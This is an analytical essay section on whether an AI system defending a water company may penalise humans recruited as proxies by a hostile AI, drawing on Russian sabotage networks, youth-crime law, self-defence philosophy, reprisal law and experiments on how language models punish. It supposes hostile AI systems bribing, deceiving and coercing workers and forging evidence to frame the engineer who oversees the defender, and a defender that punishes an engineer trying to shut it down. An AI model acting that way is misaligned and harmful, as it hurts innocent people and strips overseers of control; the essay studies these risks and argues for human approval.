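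## What happened when states and gangs acted through others

Governments and criminal gangs were attacking through other people long before AI systems could. Their record gives some idea of why attackers use people despite the trouble, and of what changes when the target punishes those people, though a hostile AI system might behave differently.

### Why states use proxies and what they lose

A state that arms a rebel group or pays a saboteur saves money and the lives of its own soldiers. Local people can also enter places that a foreign officer can't, and the state can deny involvement if something goes wrong.

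Political scientists often analyse these arrangements with principal-agent theory, which covers cases where one party (the principal) gives a task to another (the agent) whose interests differ and whose conduct it can't fully observe. In 2010 Daniel Byman and Sarah Kreps applied the theory to state-sponsored terrorism in *Agents of Destruction?*, and Idean Salehyan applied it to foreign support for rebels in *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations*. Salehyan argues that backing rebels can be cheaper than fighting directly, but that the sponsor loses some control over its own policy. The rebels may use the weapons for their own aims, and the sponsor may not know beforehand which groups are competent or loyal.

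Sponsors also lose skill and secrecy. In September 2024 Richard Moore, then head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said that Russia had to rely on criminals, who "are not reliable" and "not particularly professional", and that the authorities could usually catch them. *'Make a Molotov Cocktail'* (2024), an investigation by the journalists' network OCCRP, quotes the remark.

A sponsor can keep more control by screening its recruits, supervising them and paying by results, but all of this requires contact, which makes the sponsor's involvement harder to deny. In the pump-room case, for example, if the sender wants proof before paying that the technician plugged in the device, it has to ask for a photograph, and that request is another message investigators could find.

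A state under attack by proxies has four main choices, and it can combine them.

| Choice | What a state can do | What the water company's defender can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the proxy | Arrest or kill the people who carry out attacks | Stop them and report them, but not penalise them | The sponsor can recruit replacements |
| Press the sponsor | Expel diplomats, impose sanctions, threaten force | Penalise the hostile AI system | The sponsor may be unknown or have little to lose |
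| Defend | Guard likely targets | Disable unknown devices | The attacker can look for an easier target |
| Expose | Publish the evidence | Warn other companies and likely recruits | The sponsor may not care |

The case studies in *Proxy Wars*, a 2019 book edited by Eli Berman and David Lake, mostly concern powerful states that want a local government or group to suppress violence on its own territory. Berman and Lake conclude that these proxies usually respond when rewards and punishments depend on what they do, and that unconditional aid achieves little if the proxy has other priorities. A government could use the same approach with a hosting company that ignores warnings about a hostile AI system on its servers. The defender could warn the company or refuse its traffic, but the non-retaliation rule would stop the defender from penalising the company's owners.

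### Russia's recruits in Europe

Russia has run the best-documented recent campaign of this kind. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it has paid people to carry out arson, sabotage and vandalism in European countries that support Ukraine. *Mapping Russia's covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (Schuurman, Leiden University, 2026) analysed 145 of these "low-level agents". Most were men, typically in their mid-thirties, and a disproportionate number were Ukrainian, Russian, Moldovan or Bulgarian.

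Two research organisations, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) and GLOBSEC, keep a similar dataset. Their latest update, ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), lists 172 perpetrators and 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026, including 31 in Poland and 20 in France. The two datasets probably share many cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

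About 95% of the perpetrators in the ICCT dataset had no formal connection to Russian intelligence. Money was the most common motive, even among the 26 people with clear pro-Kremlin views. Nearly all of those 26 knew who they were working for. Recruiters often began with a small, simple task and gradually offered more serious work for higher pay. Roughly half of the perpetrators travelled to the target country for the job and left right after, and most of these travellers received only a few hundred euros.

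That is very little pay for work that can lead to years in prison. Some of the jobs were minor, such as putting up stickers, but the low pay suggests that many recruits charged for only a small part of their risk. Punishing such people would do little to raise the sponsor's costs.

#### How recruitment works

In July 2024 journalists posing as a fictional Estonian called Valeri Ivanov wrote to "Privet Bot", a Telegram account that a pro-Russian channel had advertised to its 550,000 subscribers. Despite the account's name, a person appeared to be writing the replies. According to OCCRP, the recruiter asked about Ivanov's military experience and offered at least $10,000 for a mission such as burning a military vehicle. The recruiter first wanted Ivanov to practise with a Molotov cocktail in a forest and send a video. When Ivanov asked for the address of a fuel depot to attack, the recruiter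 told him to suggest a target himself.

Nobody has linked this account to a particular attack. But the reporters showed the conversation to officials at five European security agencies, and four confirmed that it closely resembled cases they had seen. A German security source described low-level agents as "cheap, fast and safe" and said these agents often don't know whether they are working for a secret service or organised crime. Many are still knowing proxies, because someone who burns down a warehouse knows it is an attack even if they don't know who ordered it.

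Some recruiters also lie about the purpose of an attack. After one arson attempt failed, Russian handlers offered a bounty in a white supremacist Telegram group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived in the house, according to ICCT. An AI system could easily copy this method by giving each group it contacted a different reason to attack the same building.

#### How the networks hide their sponsor

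Schuurman used social network analysis, which maps who was in contact with whom, and found that the networks are strongly hierarchical and divided into compartments. Intelligence officers appear to work through handlers and intermediaries, so an arrested recruit may be able to name only the next person in the chain. But the officers did not always follow their own security practices, and their mistakes sometimes exposed direct links between recruits and Russian intelligence. *Russia's low-level agents*, the journal article on the study, concludes that these links make it harder for Moscow to claim ignorance.

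The term "disposable agents" is also somewhat misleading. More than a third of the people Schuurman studied took part in several operations, and over a quarter worked in several countries. *Dismissing Russian Agents as Disposable Misses How Espionage Works* (2026), a commentary in The Moscow Times, a Russian newspaper in exile, argues that Russian services hope low-level agents will advance, as some did in Soviet times. If so, Russia loses both a current agent and a possible higher-level one with each arrest.

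These figures cover only identified agents. An agent who carries out five attacks has more chances to get caught than one who carries out a single attack, so the true share of repeat agents may be lower. It could also be higher if experienced agents are better at avoiding arrest.

An AI system might follow its security procedures more consistently than an overworked intelligence officer. But if the procedures had a flaw, the system could make the same mistake in every conversation, which would help investigators connect attacks that looked unrelated.

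### Did arresting the recruits help?

European authorities have arrested many of these people, and the ICCT data show fewer recent incidents. Of the 151 incidents, 139 happened before about mid-2025 and 12 in the following eight months, a fall from about 3.5 a month to about 1.5.

The fall may not be real, because many cases become public only when an investigation ends. The February 2026 update added 29 older incidents that the researchers had previously missed, 20 of them from 2024. If about 16 more incidents from the recent period come to light, the apparent fall will disappear. ICCT says the campaign has not abated and the true number of incidents is probably higher. Germany alone recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, but authorities there rarely identify the perpetrators, so they often can't say whether Russia was responsible.

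Even a real fall would not prove that the arrests caused it, since European countries also improved their security and Russia may have changed its priorities. We therefore can't tell from the available data how much the arrests reduced the campaign. The data do show that the arrests did not end it, although the recruits faced prison. An attacker can evidently find proxies worthwhile when no rule protects them.

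Arrests still have some value, because they stop a saboteur from carrying out the next attack and may turn up a phone full of messages from the handler. But Russia has sometimes replaced people quickly. In September 2024, after two men failed to burn equipment at a Lithuanian company that supplies Ukraine's military, a second pair travelled from Spain to try again and also failed to set it alight.

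Europe's expulsion of Russian diplomats may have pushed Russia to recruit amateurs. European governments expelled hundreds of diplomats after the invasion, and Russian intelligence then turned from professional spies to vulnerable recruits, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Turns to Vulnerable Recruits as Europe Shuts Down Traditional Spy Networks*. This resembles what we would expect from the argument against the non-retaliation rule, because acting directly became harder and the attacker began to use other people. However, security experts and intelligence officials told OCCRP that the war had also tied up Russia's more sophisticated intelligence resources. Russia might therefore have turned to amateurs even if Europe had expelled nobody.

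#### An AI system with thousands of recruits

Mass recruitment on social media costs very little, but so few attempts succeed that Indrek Kannik, who directs an Estonian security research centre, calls it "trash fishing". A Russian handler can manage only a limited number of conversations with potential recruits, while an AI system could hold thousands at once. If, for example, one approach in 500 leads to an attack, a handler who makes 100 approaches a month will produce an attack about every five months, whereas an AI system that makes 50,000 could produce 100 a month. Arresting ten recruits would interrupt the handler's work for years but make little difference to the AI system.

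This advantage is smaller when the attack requires one of the few people with a pass to the pump room. Mass recruitment is a greater threat to targets that almost anyone can reach, such as parked vehicles or unguarded cables.

Exposure may also affect an AI system differently. Other countries can expel Russia's diplomats and restrict its trade, yet Russia continued the campaign. A hostile AI system that runs on its own machines may have no reputation to protect and no government that others can press. But one that depends on a commercial account could lose everything if its provider learned what it was doing, so it would have more reason than Russia to fear exposure. It is hard to say in general which case is more likely.

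*Instrumentalised Migration and Russia's 'Disposable Agents'*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, criticises Europe for treating deniable acts as isolated when they belong to a wider campaign. Defenders could easily repeat this mistake when an AI system is behind the attacks. Twenty water companies might each dismiss a bribed technician without anyone noticing that the same system had bribed all 20.

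### When gangs recruit children

Swedish gangs' use of children under 15 is a better test than Russia's use of recruits of whether protecting people makes them more attractive as proxies, because the law protected the children but not the recruits.

Swedish police could still investigate a child under 15 for a serious crime, according to *Skärpta regler för unga lagöverträdare*, a 2026 report by the Swedish parliament's justice committee (Justitieutskottet). Prosecutors could ask a court to decide whether the child had committed the crime, but the court could not impose a sentence, and social services dealt with the child. The non-retaliation rule similarly lets the defender investigate people, stop them and report them.

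Sweden has no official statistics on crimes by children under 15, so it is hard to tell how far the gangs have shifted towards using them. The leaders of the governing parties said that suspected felonies involving such children had doubled in a decade, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sweden Seeks to Cut Age of Criminal Responsibility to 13* (2025). Police estimate that about 17,500 people are active in criminal networks and that 5% of them, or roughly 875, are under 18. Most gang members are therefore adults, despite the heavier penalties they face. But the estimate doesn't show who carries out the shootings, and a gang could give its riskiest jobs to a few children.

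#### What Sweden changed

Sweden's new limit of 14 took effect on 10 September 2026. It covers crimes that carry a minimum of four years in prison, and attempting, preparing or conspiring to commit them. A second law, Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i brottsbalken* (2026), restores the general limit of 15 on 10 September 2031. In the Riksdag debate, the Social Democrat Teresa Carvalho said her party would vote for the cut as a five-year trial with an evaluation.

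The government dropped its original proposal for a limit of 13 when it became clear that it lacked the votes. Lagrådet, the council that examines draft laws, had also advised against the proposal in *Skärpta regler för unga lagöverträdare* (2026), partly because the government had not prepared it properly. The council saw no evidence that a lower limit would reduce crime and warned that crime might spread to even younger children.

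According to Justitieutskottet, the government conceded that criminal networks might respond by recruiting younger children. It did not think this risk justified keeping the old limit, and argued that a sentence can sometimes prevent a child's recruitment. In explaining the change, the government said it put more weight on protecting the public from people who have committed serious crimes, on justice for victims and on public confidence in the legal system than on an expected fall in crime.

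The concern about younger recruits seems reasonable. The government argued for a limit of 13 using police examples that included serious crimes by children of 11 and 12, and especially by 13-year-olds. A Swedish gang that wants a child the courts can't sentence may now only have to recruit a 12-year-old instead of a 13-year-old.

### Denmark's experiment with a lower age limit

Denmark lowered its age of criminal responsibility from 15 to 14 in July 2010 and raised it back to 15 in March 2012. This change provides better evidence because it has ended and researchers have studied the results.

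Youth crime was already falling before the reform, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading. In their 2017 working paper, Damm and colleagues therefore estimated the trend on each side of the reform date and looked for a jump at that date. They measured whether each child had at least one charge under the penal code in a given month, and adjusted for age, season, family background and police district. Danish police record an "as if charge" when a suspect is too young to prosecute, so the researchers could count offences by 14-year-olds the same way under both age limits.

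Ignorance of the law probably doesn't explain why the reform failed to deter 14-year-olds, since national newspapers had mentioned the age limit more than 300 times in the year before the reform. The researchers later found an increase in reported crime, which is harder to interpret because police may have pursued some cases more actively once those cases could lead to a conviction. However, the law already required police to register younger offenders.

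The reform also seems to have harmed some of the children it affected. According to Schrøder (2017), an article from Aarhus University, 14-year-olds who had committed an offence were 10% more likely to reoffend within 18 months if their cases went through the legal system. Young offenders affected by the reform were also less likely to be in a regular ninth-grade class, and those who took the final exam got lower grades. Damm and colleagues think this fits a labelling effect, in which being treated as a criminal makes a young person more likely to keep offending.

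The offences and penalties were mostly minor, which limits what the study can show about gangs. About 68% of the offences by 14-year-olds during the reform were property crimes, and shoplifting alone made up 26%. Of the convictions in 2011, 71% led to a fine and only 2% to a prison sentence. The most serious offenders aged 10 to 17 went to the same secure institutions whether or not they were above the age limit, so the reform may not have changed the consequences much for a child considering a shooting.

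The lack of change among 13-year-olds could also hide two opposite effects. Damm and colleagues point out that younger children might replace 14-year-olds who drop out of crime, but might also copy them and commit fewer crimes.

### Do gangs respond to harsher penalties?

The strongest evidence that legal protection affects who commits gang crimes comes from Brazil, where the jump in punishment is much larger. Montolio and Oliveira, in *Law incentives for juvenile recruiting by drug trafficking gangs*, studied 59,117 arrests in the state of Rio de Janeiro in 2016 and the first half of 2017. When Brazilians come under the adult penal code at 18, the time served in custody for homicide rises from about nine months to nearly five years. For drug trafficking, most minors receive no custody and the others rarely get more than three months, while adults serve about two years.

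The researchers counted arrests by age in weeks and compared people just under 18 with people just over 18. The two groups should be very similar except for the law that applies to them. Arrests for homicide and attempted homicide were 35–40% lower just over 18, and arrests for drug trafficking were 3–9% lower.

The homicide result is large but rests on small numbers, since the fall is fewer than two arrests per week of age. The drug result is less convincing. When the researchers repeated the test at 17 and 19, where no comparable change in the law occurs, some models showed upward jumps of about the same size. Minors in Rio also commonly take the blame for adults' drug offences because they will be punished so lightly. Part of the fall in drug arrests at 18 may therefore reflect who takes the blame, and having minors take it is itself a way for gangs to exploit their legal protection.

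An earlier study of arrests in Rio found a fall in drug-related crimes at age 18 but no significant fall in violent ones. Montolio and Oliveira argue that it missed the effect on homicide because it combined homicides with robberies, which are far more common. In their own data, robbery arrests rose at 18. They suggest that a first-time adult robber may receive a lighter punishment than a 17-year-old with a record.

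The homicide result has two possible explanations. Some young people may stop killing when they turn 18 because they fear prison, which would mean fewer murders. Or gangs may give the same murders to 17-year-olds instead, in which case arrests would fall among 18-year-olds and rise among 17-year-olds while the number of victims stayed the same. The study can't distinguish between the two, and it doesn't identify which suspects a gang had recruited.

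Either way, the Brazilian finding supports the concern about the non-retaliation rule more than the Danish finding does. It suggests that a large gap in punishment can change who carries out serious violence, even though a small gap had no visible deterrent effect on shoplifters and vandals in Denmark. If courts still punished people who knowingly acted as proxies, the rule would create a smaller gap than Brazil's, because the defender would withhold only its own penalties.

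### Lowering protection or pursuing recruiters

Governments can also leave the children's protection in place and pursue the adults who hire them. In April 2025 the European police agency Europol set up a taskforce called GRIMM to deal with violence for hire. It now covers 11 countries. In its first year the taskforce identified more than 1,400 people and its work led to 280 arrests (Blackburn, 2026, *Europol GRIMM taskforce nets 280 arrests as 'violence for hire' spreads*). TechRadar's *Europol cracks down on violence-as-a-service network* gives a breakdown of the first six months: 84 recruiters, 63 perpetrators, 40 other helpers and 6 instigators who ordered the violence.

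So police can sometimes reach the people behind the perpetrators. But the instigators made up only about 3% of these arrests, and some of the most wanted suspects are still free. We also can't tell from the totals how many attacks the taskforce prevented, and no study has compared this approach with a lower age limit.

Pursuing recruiters still looks better than lowering the age limit. When it fails, police have wasted effort or arrested a recruiter the gang can replace. A lower age limit affects every child who commits a crime it covers, including those no gang recruited, and the Danish results suggest that prosecution can make some of them more likely to reoffend. Lowering the limit also gives gangs a reason to recruit younger children, which pursuing recruiters does not.

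Alongside its lower limit, Sweden is trying a reform that lets the authorities search homes and collect biometric data in more cases involving children under 15, according to the Riksdag's *Better opportunities to investigate offences committed by children*. This could help police find the adult who gave the order without sentencing the child. But searches are intrusive, and a defender that wanted similar powers over technicians would need approval from a human authority.

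The comparison with child recruits fails in one important way. An age limit still protects younger children when older ones lose their immunity, but the non-retaliation rule protects everyone, so a sender has no specially protected group of humans to look for. An exception for knowing proxies would create such a group, because unwitting people would keep their protection.

Human recruiters are also easier to deter than AI systems. A gang member who hires children may fear prison, and an arrest deprives the gang of that person's contacts and experience. If an AI system does the recruiting, police have no recruiter to arrest. Even if investigators shut the system down, a copy could resume the same conversations within minutes unless they had also found its accounts.

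## Whether proxies should lose their protection

If nobody can arrest the AI that recruited a person, punishing the person becomes more tempting. A proxy exception would let the defender do so. Punishing someone needs a different justification from stopping them, so the exception would be more than a small extension of self-defence, though it can look like one because the defender may already use some force on people to stop an attack.

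Suppose the defender sees the technician on camera, still holding the device. The defender can cut power to the socket, lock the pump-room door or sound an alarm. These measures may leave the technician in the dark for an hour, but they keep the pumps running. By the next morning, the device is dead and the technician is at home. Emptying the technician's bank account would no longer protect the pumps from this attack, so the defender would need another reason to do it.

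### Stopping someone who is not at fault

Philosophers still argue about how much force anyone may use on a person who endangers others through no fault of their own, as in a case that Robert Nozick described in 1974. The wind blows a person down a well, and the fall will crush somebody at the bottom, who can survive only by vaporising the falling person with a ray gun. If the person at the bottom doesn't fire, the falling person will live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) compares the main answers.

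Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Self-Defense* starts with a villainous attacker, whom almost everyone agrees the victim may kill. Thomson argues that the person in the well may fire at the falling person for the same reason. Neither the villain nor the falling person has a right to kill, so each would violate the victim's rights by killing them, whether or not they are to blame. Critics reply that a falling stone has no right to kill either, and nobody thinks that stones violate rights. Thomson's reasoning also seems to permit killing someone who innocently blocks the way out of a fire, a conclusion Thomson rejects.

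Michael Otsuka (1994), in *Killing the innocent in self-defense*, reached the opposite conclusion. He argued that the falling person is no more responsible for the danger than a bystander would be, so if it is wrong to kill a bystander to save yourself, it is wrong to kill the falling person too.

In *Self-Defense and the Problem of the Innocent Attacker* (1994), Jeff McMahan argued that blame best explains why a victim may kill an ordinary attacker, which makes blameless attackers the hard case. He later held that people can be liable to defensive force without being to blame, provided they knowingly took a risk. On this view, a careful driver whose car goes out of control is liable because drivers know that cars can kill, but someone who makes a call on a phone that a terrorist has secretly wired to a bomb is not, because they had no reason to think the call was dangerous.

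The rigged phone closely resembles the pump-room case. A technician who believes the device is a temperature sensor is like the caller, while one who wonders why the job pays $2,000 is more like the driver. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the difference between caller and driver seems to be one of degree, which is a weak basis for deciding who may be killed.

The table applies three grounds for defensive force to people a sender might use. The entries are interpretations, since none of these philosophers wrote about AI proxies.

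| Ground for using force | Suspected nothing | Suspected something | Blackmailed | Knew and took the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being to blame | No | Depends how much | Depends on the threat | Yes |
| Causing the danger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Knowingly taking a risk | No | Probably | Yes, though perhaps less force | Yes |

All three allow force against the paid accomplice, and dividing the work among many people may not change that. In one of the encyclopedia's cases, a murderer offers people $20 to help drown a victim in a bath. A hundred litres of water is enough to drown the victim, and 110 helpers pour in a litre each. No single helper makes a difference, but it still seems plausible that the victim is permitted to kill one of them if there is no other way to escape.

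A fourth approach lets people give extra weight to their own survival. The person in the well may then fire even though the falling person has done nothing to lose their rights. This reasoning applies less well to an AI system guarding a water company, because the system isn't saving its own life. McMahan also doubts that outsiders may kill a blameless attacker, except perhaps to save someone close to them.

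Blameless attackers are also entitled to more care than blameworthy ones. In McMahan's account, a victim must always retreat from a blameless attacker if retreating is at least as safe as killing, and may have to accept a tiny extra risk to injure the attacker rather than kill them. By the same reasoning, the defender should switch to manual pumping if that would protect the public just as well as trapping the technician behind a steel door would.

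### Why stopping does not lead to punishing

McMahan distinguishes between being liable to a harm and deserving it. If the technician is liable and somebody has to suffer, it is just for the technician to be the one who does. If nobody has to suffer, there is no reason to harm the technician. By contrast, if people deserve a harm, it is bad when they escape it. McMahan bases self-defence on liability, so the justification for harming the technician ends when the danger ends, even if the technician knew exactly what the device was for.

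Some philosophers reject this account of liability. Imagine a poisoner whose victim has already swallowed a fatal dose with no antidote. Some think the poisoner is no longer liable to defensive harm, since nothing can now prevent the death. Others think liability depends only on what the poisoner did, although they still regard pointless harm as wrong. Philosophers also debate cases in which victims fight back with no hope of surviving. One proposed justification, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links to a 2026 article by William Bell, is that resistance gives the aggressor what they deserve. But a defender who relied on this argument would have to show what the technician deserves and why an AI system should be the one to impose it.

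Punishment could also protect people by deterring the next attack. McMahan suggests, without developing the idea, that a theory of punishment could allow harming guilty people to prevent harm to innocent ones. A proxy exception needs an argument like that. Such an argument would apply only to guilty people, so it couldn't justify penalising the technician who believed in the temperature sensor.

### When civilians lose protection in war

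If a technician is bribed in peacetime, the police handle it and the law of war doesn't apply. That law is still a useful comparison, because governments have had to decide what happens when civilians join in the fighting, and they have separate rules for stopping those civilians and for retaliating.

The rule on stopping is Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Civilians are safe from attack except while they are taking "a direct part in hostilities". Nils Melzer (2009), in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, explains how the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reads that phrase. An act counts as direct participation if it passes three tests:

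1. It is likely to damage one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects from attack.
2. It causes that harm directly, or forms an integral part of a joint operation that does.
3. Its design is to help one side by harming the other.

The third test concerns the purpose of the act, and a person's state of mind rarely matters. A civilian forced to take part can lose protection, and so can a child. But a driver who doesn't know the vehicle carries a remote-controlled bomb remains protected, because that driver isn't taking part in any meaningful sense. If the same tests applied at the water company, the deceived technician would remain protected, but the blackmailed operator would lose protection while turning the valve.

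A civilian operator loses protection because of military necessity, so the loss lasts only as long as the participation does. Melzer says that it is "not a sanction for criminal behaviour". Travelling to and from an attack counts as participation, as does preparing for a specific operation, but general fundraising does not. Once the civilian has finished, attacking them is unlawful again, although prosecutors can still charge them. This applies even to someone who has taken part several times, because past participation doesn't reliably predict what that person will do next. An attacker who is in doubt must presume that the person is protected.

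Soldiers can object that this lets a farmer fight every night and be safe from attack every morning. The guidance partly addresses the objection by saying that members of an organised armed group whose continuing job is to fight can be attacked for as long as they have that job. In 2006 Israel's High Court ruled similarly that civilians who join a terrorist organisation and carry out a chain of attacks with short rests in between have no immunity during the rests. The guidance is only the ICRC's reading of the law, and some of the experts it consulted disagreed with parts of it.

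A defender could treat someone on a sender's regular payroll in the same way and keep their pass locked between jobs. The lock would still serve to stop the next attack. Even against a full-time fighter, the guidance allows only the force actually necessary for a legitimate military purpose.

### The ban on reprisals

Article 51(6) bans reprisals against civilians. A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act that one side commits to make the other side obey the law. The ban applies even if the enemy has already attacked civilians.

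The ICTY considered the ban in *The Prosecutor v. Zoran Kupreskic* (2000), a case about the April 1993 attack on Ahmići, a Bosnian Muslim village. The defence argued that Muslim forces had attacked Croats in similar ways. The judges replied that this could never justify the attack, because most duties under humanitarian law do not depend on how the other side behaves.

In the judgment, extracts of which appear in a casebook published by the ICRC, the judges called reprisals "inherently a barbarous means of seeking compliance with international law". They reasoned that an army typically resorts to reprisals when the people responsible are unknown or out of reach, and takes revenge on more vulnerable people instead. A defender that can't reach the AI that sent a technician, and retaliates against the technician instead, would be doing something uncomfortably similar. The comparison is weaker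 for a paid accomplice, who has at least done something wrong, whereas the victims of a reprisal may share only a nationality with the culprits.

The judges admitted that state practice gave their view little support. The United States, France, India and Israel, among others, had not ratified the protocol. The judges nevertheless found that the ban had become binding on every state, relying mainly on what governments appeared to accept as law and on the demands of humanity. They didn't strictly need this finding, since Croatia and Bosnia had both ratified the protocol before the attack.

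Some governments wanted to keep the option of such reprisals. Iraq claimed a right to them during its war with Iran in the 1980s, and the judgment lists France in 1974 and Britain in 1998 as having claimed it hypothetically. The argument for this position is much like the argument against the non-retaliation rule. A government that permanently gives up reprisals loses a threat that might have kept its own civilians safe, and the threat of retaliation does seem to have prevented some chemical attacks in the Second World War. If no court can try the leaders who order atrocities, retaliation may be the only threat available.

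The judges answered that courts had begun to punish war crimes fairly effectively, so reprisals had lost whatever justification they once had. That was optimistic in 2000, and it doesn't help against a hostile AI system, which no court can convict. But the non-retaliation rule lets the defender penalise the hostile system itself. Similarly, Rymarczyk (2025) notes that reprisals can still be lawful under the law of war if they meet stringent conditions, and the military manuals the judges relied on allowed them only against enemy armed forces.

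The conditions on reprisals would be worth copying even for penalties on AI systems. A reprisal must be a last resort after a warning has failed, must not be excessive, and must end when the violation ends. The decision must come from the highest political or military level, never from a local commander. An AI system that guards a pump room is at most a local commander, so under the same rule it could not decide to impose a penalty.

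### The case for an exception

The most defensible exception for proxies would cover only people who knowingly acted for a hostile AI system. It would exclude anyone who acted under a serious threat, and it would cap the penalty.

There is a lot to say for removing proxies' protection. If an attack has to hurt somebody, it seems fairer that it hurt the accomplice who chose to help than people who lose their water through no choice of their own. Courts can't reach everyone, so a saboteur in a country that ignores extradition requests may keep the $2,000 and take another job next week. Penalties would also make saboteurs more expensive to hire. And a paid saboteur has no right to go unpunished, so a defender would arguably do the saboteur no wrong by imposing the penalty a fair court would have imposed.

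However, the cap makes deterrence difficult. In the earlier illustration, a penalty had to be $20,000, ten times the fee, to deter an attack through a technician who fully understood the risk, and more if the technician was careless about it. A small penalty that the defender could easily refund would be much safer but would do little to deter anyone.

The argument also assumes that the defender punishes the right people, for the right acts and by the right amount.

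### How often the defender would be wrong

Suppose that 10,000 people each commit one harmful act against a water company in a year, including thefts, vandalism and careless accidents, and that hostile AI systems directed 100 of them. The defender has a detector that catches 90% of those 100 people and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900. It flags 90 people correctly and 495 wrongly, so about 85% of the people it flags were not working for an AI system. These numbers are invented, but the test for fabricated accounts had the same problem.

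| Change to the example | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 495 | 85% |
| Detector catches 99% | 99 | 495 | 83% |
| Detector wrongly flags 1% | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| Detector wrongly flags 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| AI systems directed 1,000 of the acts | 900 | 450 | 33% |
| AI systems directed 5,000 of the acts | 4,500 | 250 | 5% |

Catching more of the real proxies barely lowers the share of wrong flags. Reducing false flags lowers it a great deal, but getting it down to 5% in the original example would require a detector that flags only about one in 2,100 ordinary cases. The share also falls if AI-directed attacks become common, which would weaken the argument from error. But if the exception worked as intended and halved the number of AI-directed acts to 50, the share would rise to 92%.

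Some of the 495 are vandals and thieves, who may well deserve a penalty from a court, but the exception doesn't cover them. The rest have done nothing worse than break a valve by accident. A correct flag also doesn't show that the person knew about the attack. If half of the 90 real proxies knew, the exception was meant for 45 of the 585 people flagged, or about 8%. At $20,000 each, the defender would take $9.9 million from the 495, who had nothing to do with a hostile AI system.

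The same detector might be adequate for stopping attacks. If a flag locks somebody's pass for an hour while a supervisor makes a phone call, 495 people are inconvenienced. Larry Alexander (2011), in *Self-Defense*, complained that writers in the huge literature on the subject had said almost nothing about how sure a defender must be before acting. Whatever the right standard is, it should be lower for defence than for punishment, because a defender that waits for certainty may be too late, while a penalty can wait for an investigation.

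### Framed workers and new threats

The error rates above account only for accidental mistakes, but a hostile AI system would try to cause them. It gains little by framing a human under the non-retaliation rule, whereas an exception for proxies would let it attack people by framing them.

Suppose a sender wants to get rid of the engineer who reviews the defender's decisions. It pays $2,000 into the engineer's account, forges a chat log in which the engineer haggles over a fee, and lets the defender find both. The defender then empties its supervisor's account, and the sender hasn't had to hire anyone or get near a pump.

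Limiting the exception to people who knew they were acting as proxies doesn't solve this, because the evidence of what they knew is mostly in their messages with the hostile AI, which writes half of them. It could make a real accomplice look innocent by sending them a cover story about temperature sensors. It could also make a deceived worker look guilty by sending them a few incriminating hints once the job was done.

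An exception would also make it easier to coerce people. If a worker found out what the device does and wanted to back out, the sender could threaten to convince the defender that the worker had knowingly taken part from the start. The sender could make a similar threat about the police today, but the police would have to investigate and a court would hear the worker's side. The threat would be far more frightening if the defender could act within minutes.

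### How language models punish

If the defender could apply a proxy exception by itself, the target of the attack would also decide who was guilty and how to punish them. An AI system might judge more calmly than an angry human victim. The available experiments give some reason to doubt this, although they used fairly old or small models.

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, compared 1,017 people with 4,068 agents running on GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Each participant watched one player divide 30 points with another. The participant had 10 points and could give up between 0 and 9 of them, depending on the round, to reduce the first player's earnings to zero.

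People punished more as the split became more unequal, and less as punishing became more expensive. The models punished more often than people overall. Their punishment jumped as soon as the split moved from 15:15 to 16:14, then stayed high however unequal it became, so they were often willing to take everything from a player who had kept one point more than half. They also paid less attention to the cost, though the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were closer to people here, while GPT-3.5 punished more when it cost more. Asking the models to rate their emotions during the task also made them punish more, and in three of the four this effect was larger than in people.

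The smaller study, Teo's working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Groups of four agents played ten rounds of a game in which each agent decided how many of its 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. In one version, agents could then give up one token to take three from another agent.

When people play this game, the threat of punishment raises contributions by about 12 tokens in the final round. Among the models, contributions fell slightly at every size. Models at three of the six sizes tended to punish the agents that had contributed most. The largest model punished low contributors instead, as most people would want, and the other two showed almost no pattern.

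These agents weren't taking revenge, since how much they punished in one round had almost no connection with whether another agent had punished them in the round before. That is mildly reassuring, but an agent that punishes the wrong party is dangerous even without a grudge. Teo calls the results on targeting unstable because they changed with model size and the wording of the instructions.

Neither study shows how the best models of late 2026 would treat a suspected saboteur. Liu and colleagues also gave their agents personas, so the results may partly reflect how the models think people behave. But both games were much easier than the defender's task, because the agents could see exactly who had done what and nobody was forging evidence. A developer who wanted a proxy exception would need tests in which the evidence is doubtful and some suspects are innocent, and neither study included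 such tests.

The most serious errors would be about the people who oversee the defender. AISI's researchers suspected Mythos 5 of motivated reasoning. A defender prone to the same fault could easily conclude that an engineer trying to switch it off was a knowing proxy, and the exception would then permit it to punish that engineer.

### Would a human court solve the problem?

A good reply to much of the criticism is to let the defending AI system only propose a penalty, and require a human court to approve it. The system would then no longer judge its own case. A judge could hear the technician, ask for bank records that the sender couldn't have altered, and insist on a high standard of proof.

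The error rate would also fall. If the court approved 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones, it would approve 81 correct penalties and about 25 wrong ones, reducing the share of mistakes from 85% to about 23%. That is still far too high for a criminal court, which would have to be much stricter. The improvement also depends on the court having its own evidence. A judge who sees only the defender's file will tend to repeat the defender's mistakes, especially if hundreds of files arrive every year.

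But if a court decides, the exception adds little, because a court with power over the technician can already fine or imprison a saboteur without the defender's help. The exception would matter mainly for people outside the court's reach, such as a worker abroad whose government won't cooperate. The defender might be able to empty that worker's bank account from anywhere. However, the court would be more likely to get the facts wrong in such a case, because the worker would probably not be at the hearing and most of the evidence would come from the defender. The worker's government might also treat the penalty as an attack on one of its citizens.

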